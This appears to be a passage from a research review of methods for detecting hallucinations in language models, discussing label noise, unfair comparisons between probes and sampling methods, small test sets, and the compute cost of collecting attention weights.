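Errors in the labels can make a detector look worse or better than it is. Suppose half the answers are wrong, and a tenth of the labels in each group are mistaken at random. A detector with a true AUROC of $A$ then appears to have

$$A' = 0.5 + (1 - 2 \times 0.1)(A - 0.5)$$

so 0.90 becomes 0.82. This affects all detectors in the same way and usually preserves their order.

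Systematic labelling mistakes are more dangerous because a probe can learn them. Liu and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its Rouge-1 score, which measures shared words, was at least 0.3. If the score balances precision and recall equally, an eight-word reply containing the correct one-word answer scores only 0.22 and counts as wrong. A probe could then get a high AUROC by recognising wordy replies, which may be easier to detect from hidden states than from token probabilities.

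Labels from a language model can also vary with the choice of judge. Agnimo and colleagues repeated their labelling with a different judge, which marked fewer long answers as hallucinated. The estimators' results hardly changed, because both judges ranked the answers similarly by quality.

Liang and colleagues point out that researchers compare results across papers that define correctness differently. This is especially a problem when a paper copies its baseline figures from earlier work. For example, the LLM-Check score did better in one paper's tests than in another's, so a new method could beat the lower figures but not the higher ones. Running every method on the same answers with the same labels avoids this problem.

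Testing all the methods in one experiment is still not enough for a fair comparison if the task suits only some of them. Aiersilan compared probes with methods that sample several answers. The probes had AUROCs of at least 0.904, while the sampling methods reached at most 0.541. But the benchmark supplied the answers, and sampling methods don't use them. When the same question appears once with a true answer and once with a false one, a sampling method gives both about the same score, so its expected AUROC is 0.5 however well it measures the model's uncertainty about the question. Aiersilan acknowledges this mismatch and does not treat the result as a general weakness of sampling.

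The same study shows how small or repetitive test sets can mislead. Each dataset had 400 items, and only 80 were used for testing. With 80 items, an AUROC of 0.91 has a standard error of about 0.03, and reporting the best of 29 or 33 layers inflates the scores if the layer was chosen on those same items. The synthetic dataset, where probes scored up to 1.00, drew its 400 items from only 78 facts. The split balanced true and false answers but did not keep items about the same fact together, so many facts almost certainly appeared in both the training and the test data, and a probe could partly memorise the answers.

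### Access and computing cost

Both signals require access to the model's internal values, which commercial services normally don't give their users. Users may get token probabilities, or only text. A second, open model can process the answers instead, as Gemma did for Llama 2, and can produce a useful detector. But the attention entropy and update lengths would then come from the second model, so they would not test either claim about the model that wrote the answers.

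Even with full access, collecting attention weights can take a lot of memory and time. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads computes about 17 billion weights for a text of 4,096 tokens, counting the full square matrix for each head. At two bytes each, they would take up 34 gigabytes, about twice as much as the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model. Fast implementations such as FlashAttention avoid storing the complete matrix by processing the tokens in blocks and keeping only running totals, so researchers who want the weights often have to switch to slower code.

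This is an engineering problem more than a fundamental limit. The weights for a single position take up only about 8 megabytes in the same model, which is enough for a measurement at the end of the prompt. Entropy can also be computed without storing any weights. If $s_j$ are the query–key scores and $Z = \sum_j e^{s_j}$, then

$$H = \log Z - \frac{1}{Z}\sum_j s_j e^{s_j}$$

Fast attention code already tracks $Z$, so it would need only one more running total for each head and position to measure dispersion. Update lengths take less computation to measure, since each component already produces its update and the length is a single number.

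Attention entropy is undefined in layers without attention weights. State-space models such as Mamba have no attention layers and instead carry information forward in a fixed-size state, while hybrid models use attention in only some layers. Update length is usually still available because the layers add vectors to a residual stream, but it is ambiguous in models with several parallel streams, which Liang and colleagues leave outside their framework.

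### Small and older models

None of these four studies tested a model with more than 13 billion parameters. Agnimo and colleagues used Llama 2 and an early version of Mistral because RAGTruth had labelled answers from them. RAGTruth's annotators marked hallucinations in answers from six models, and an internal signal is only informative about an answer if it comes from the model that wrote it. Testing a newer model in the same way would require new answers and new human annotation. Aiersilan's quantised models were more recent but had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the study included no full-precision versions for comparison.

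It is hard to predict whether internal signals would add more or less in a much larger model. If the model answers most easy questions correctly, a larger share of its remaining errors may be confident ones, where Liang and colleagues found that hidden states helped most. But in Liu and colleagues' experiment, hidden states added much less for Llama 3 than for Llama 2, because Llama 3's output probabilities were already better at predicting errors on both question-answering datasets. If output probabilities keep improving, internal signals will have less to add.
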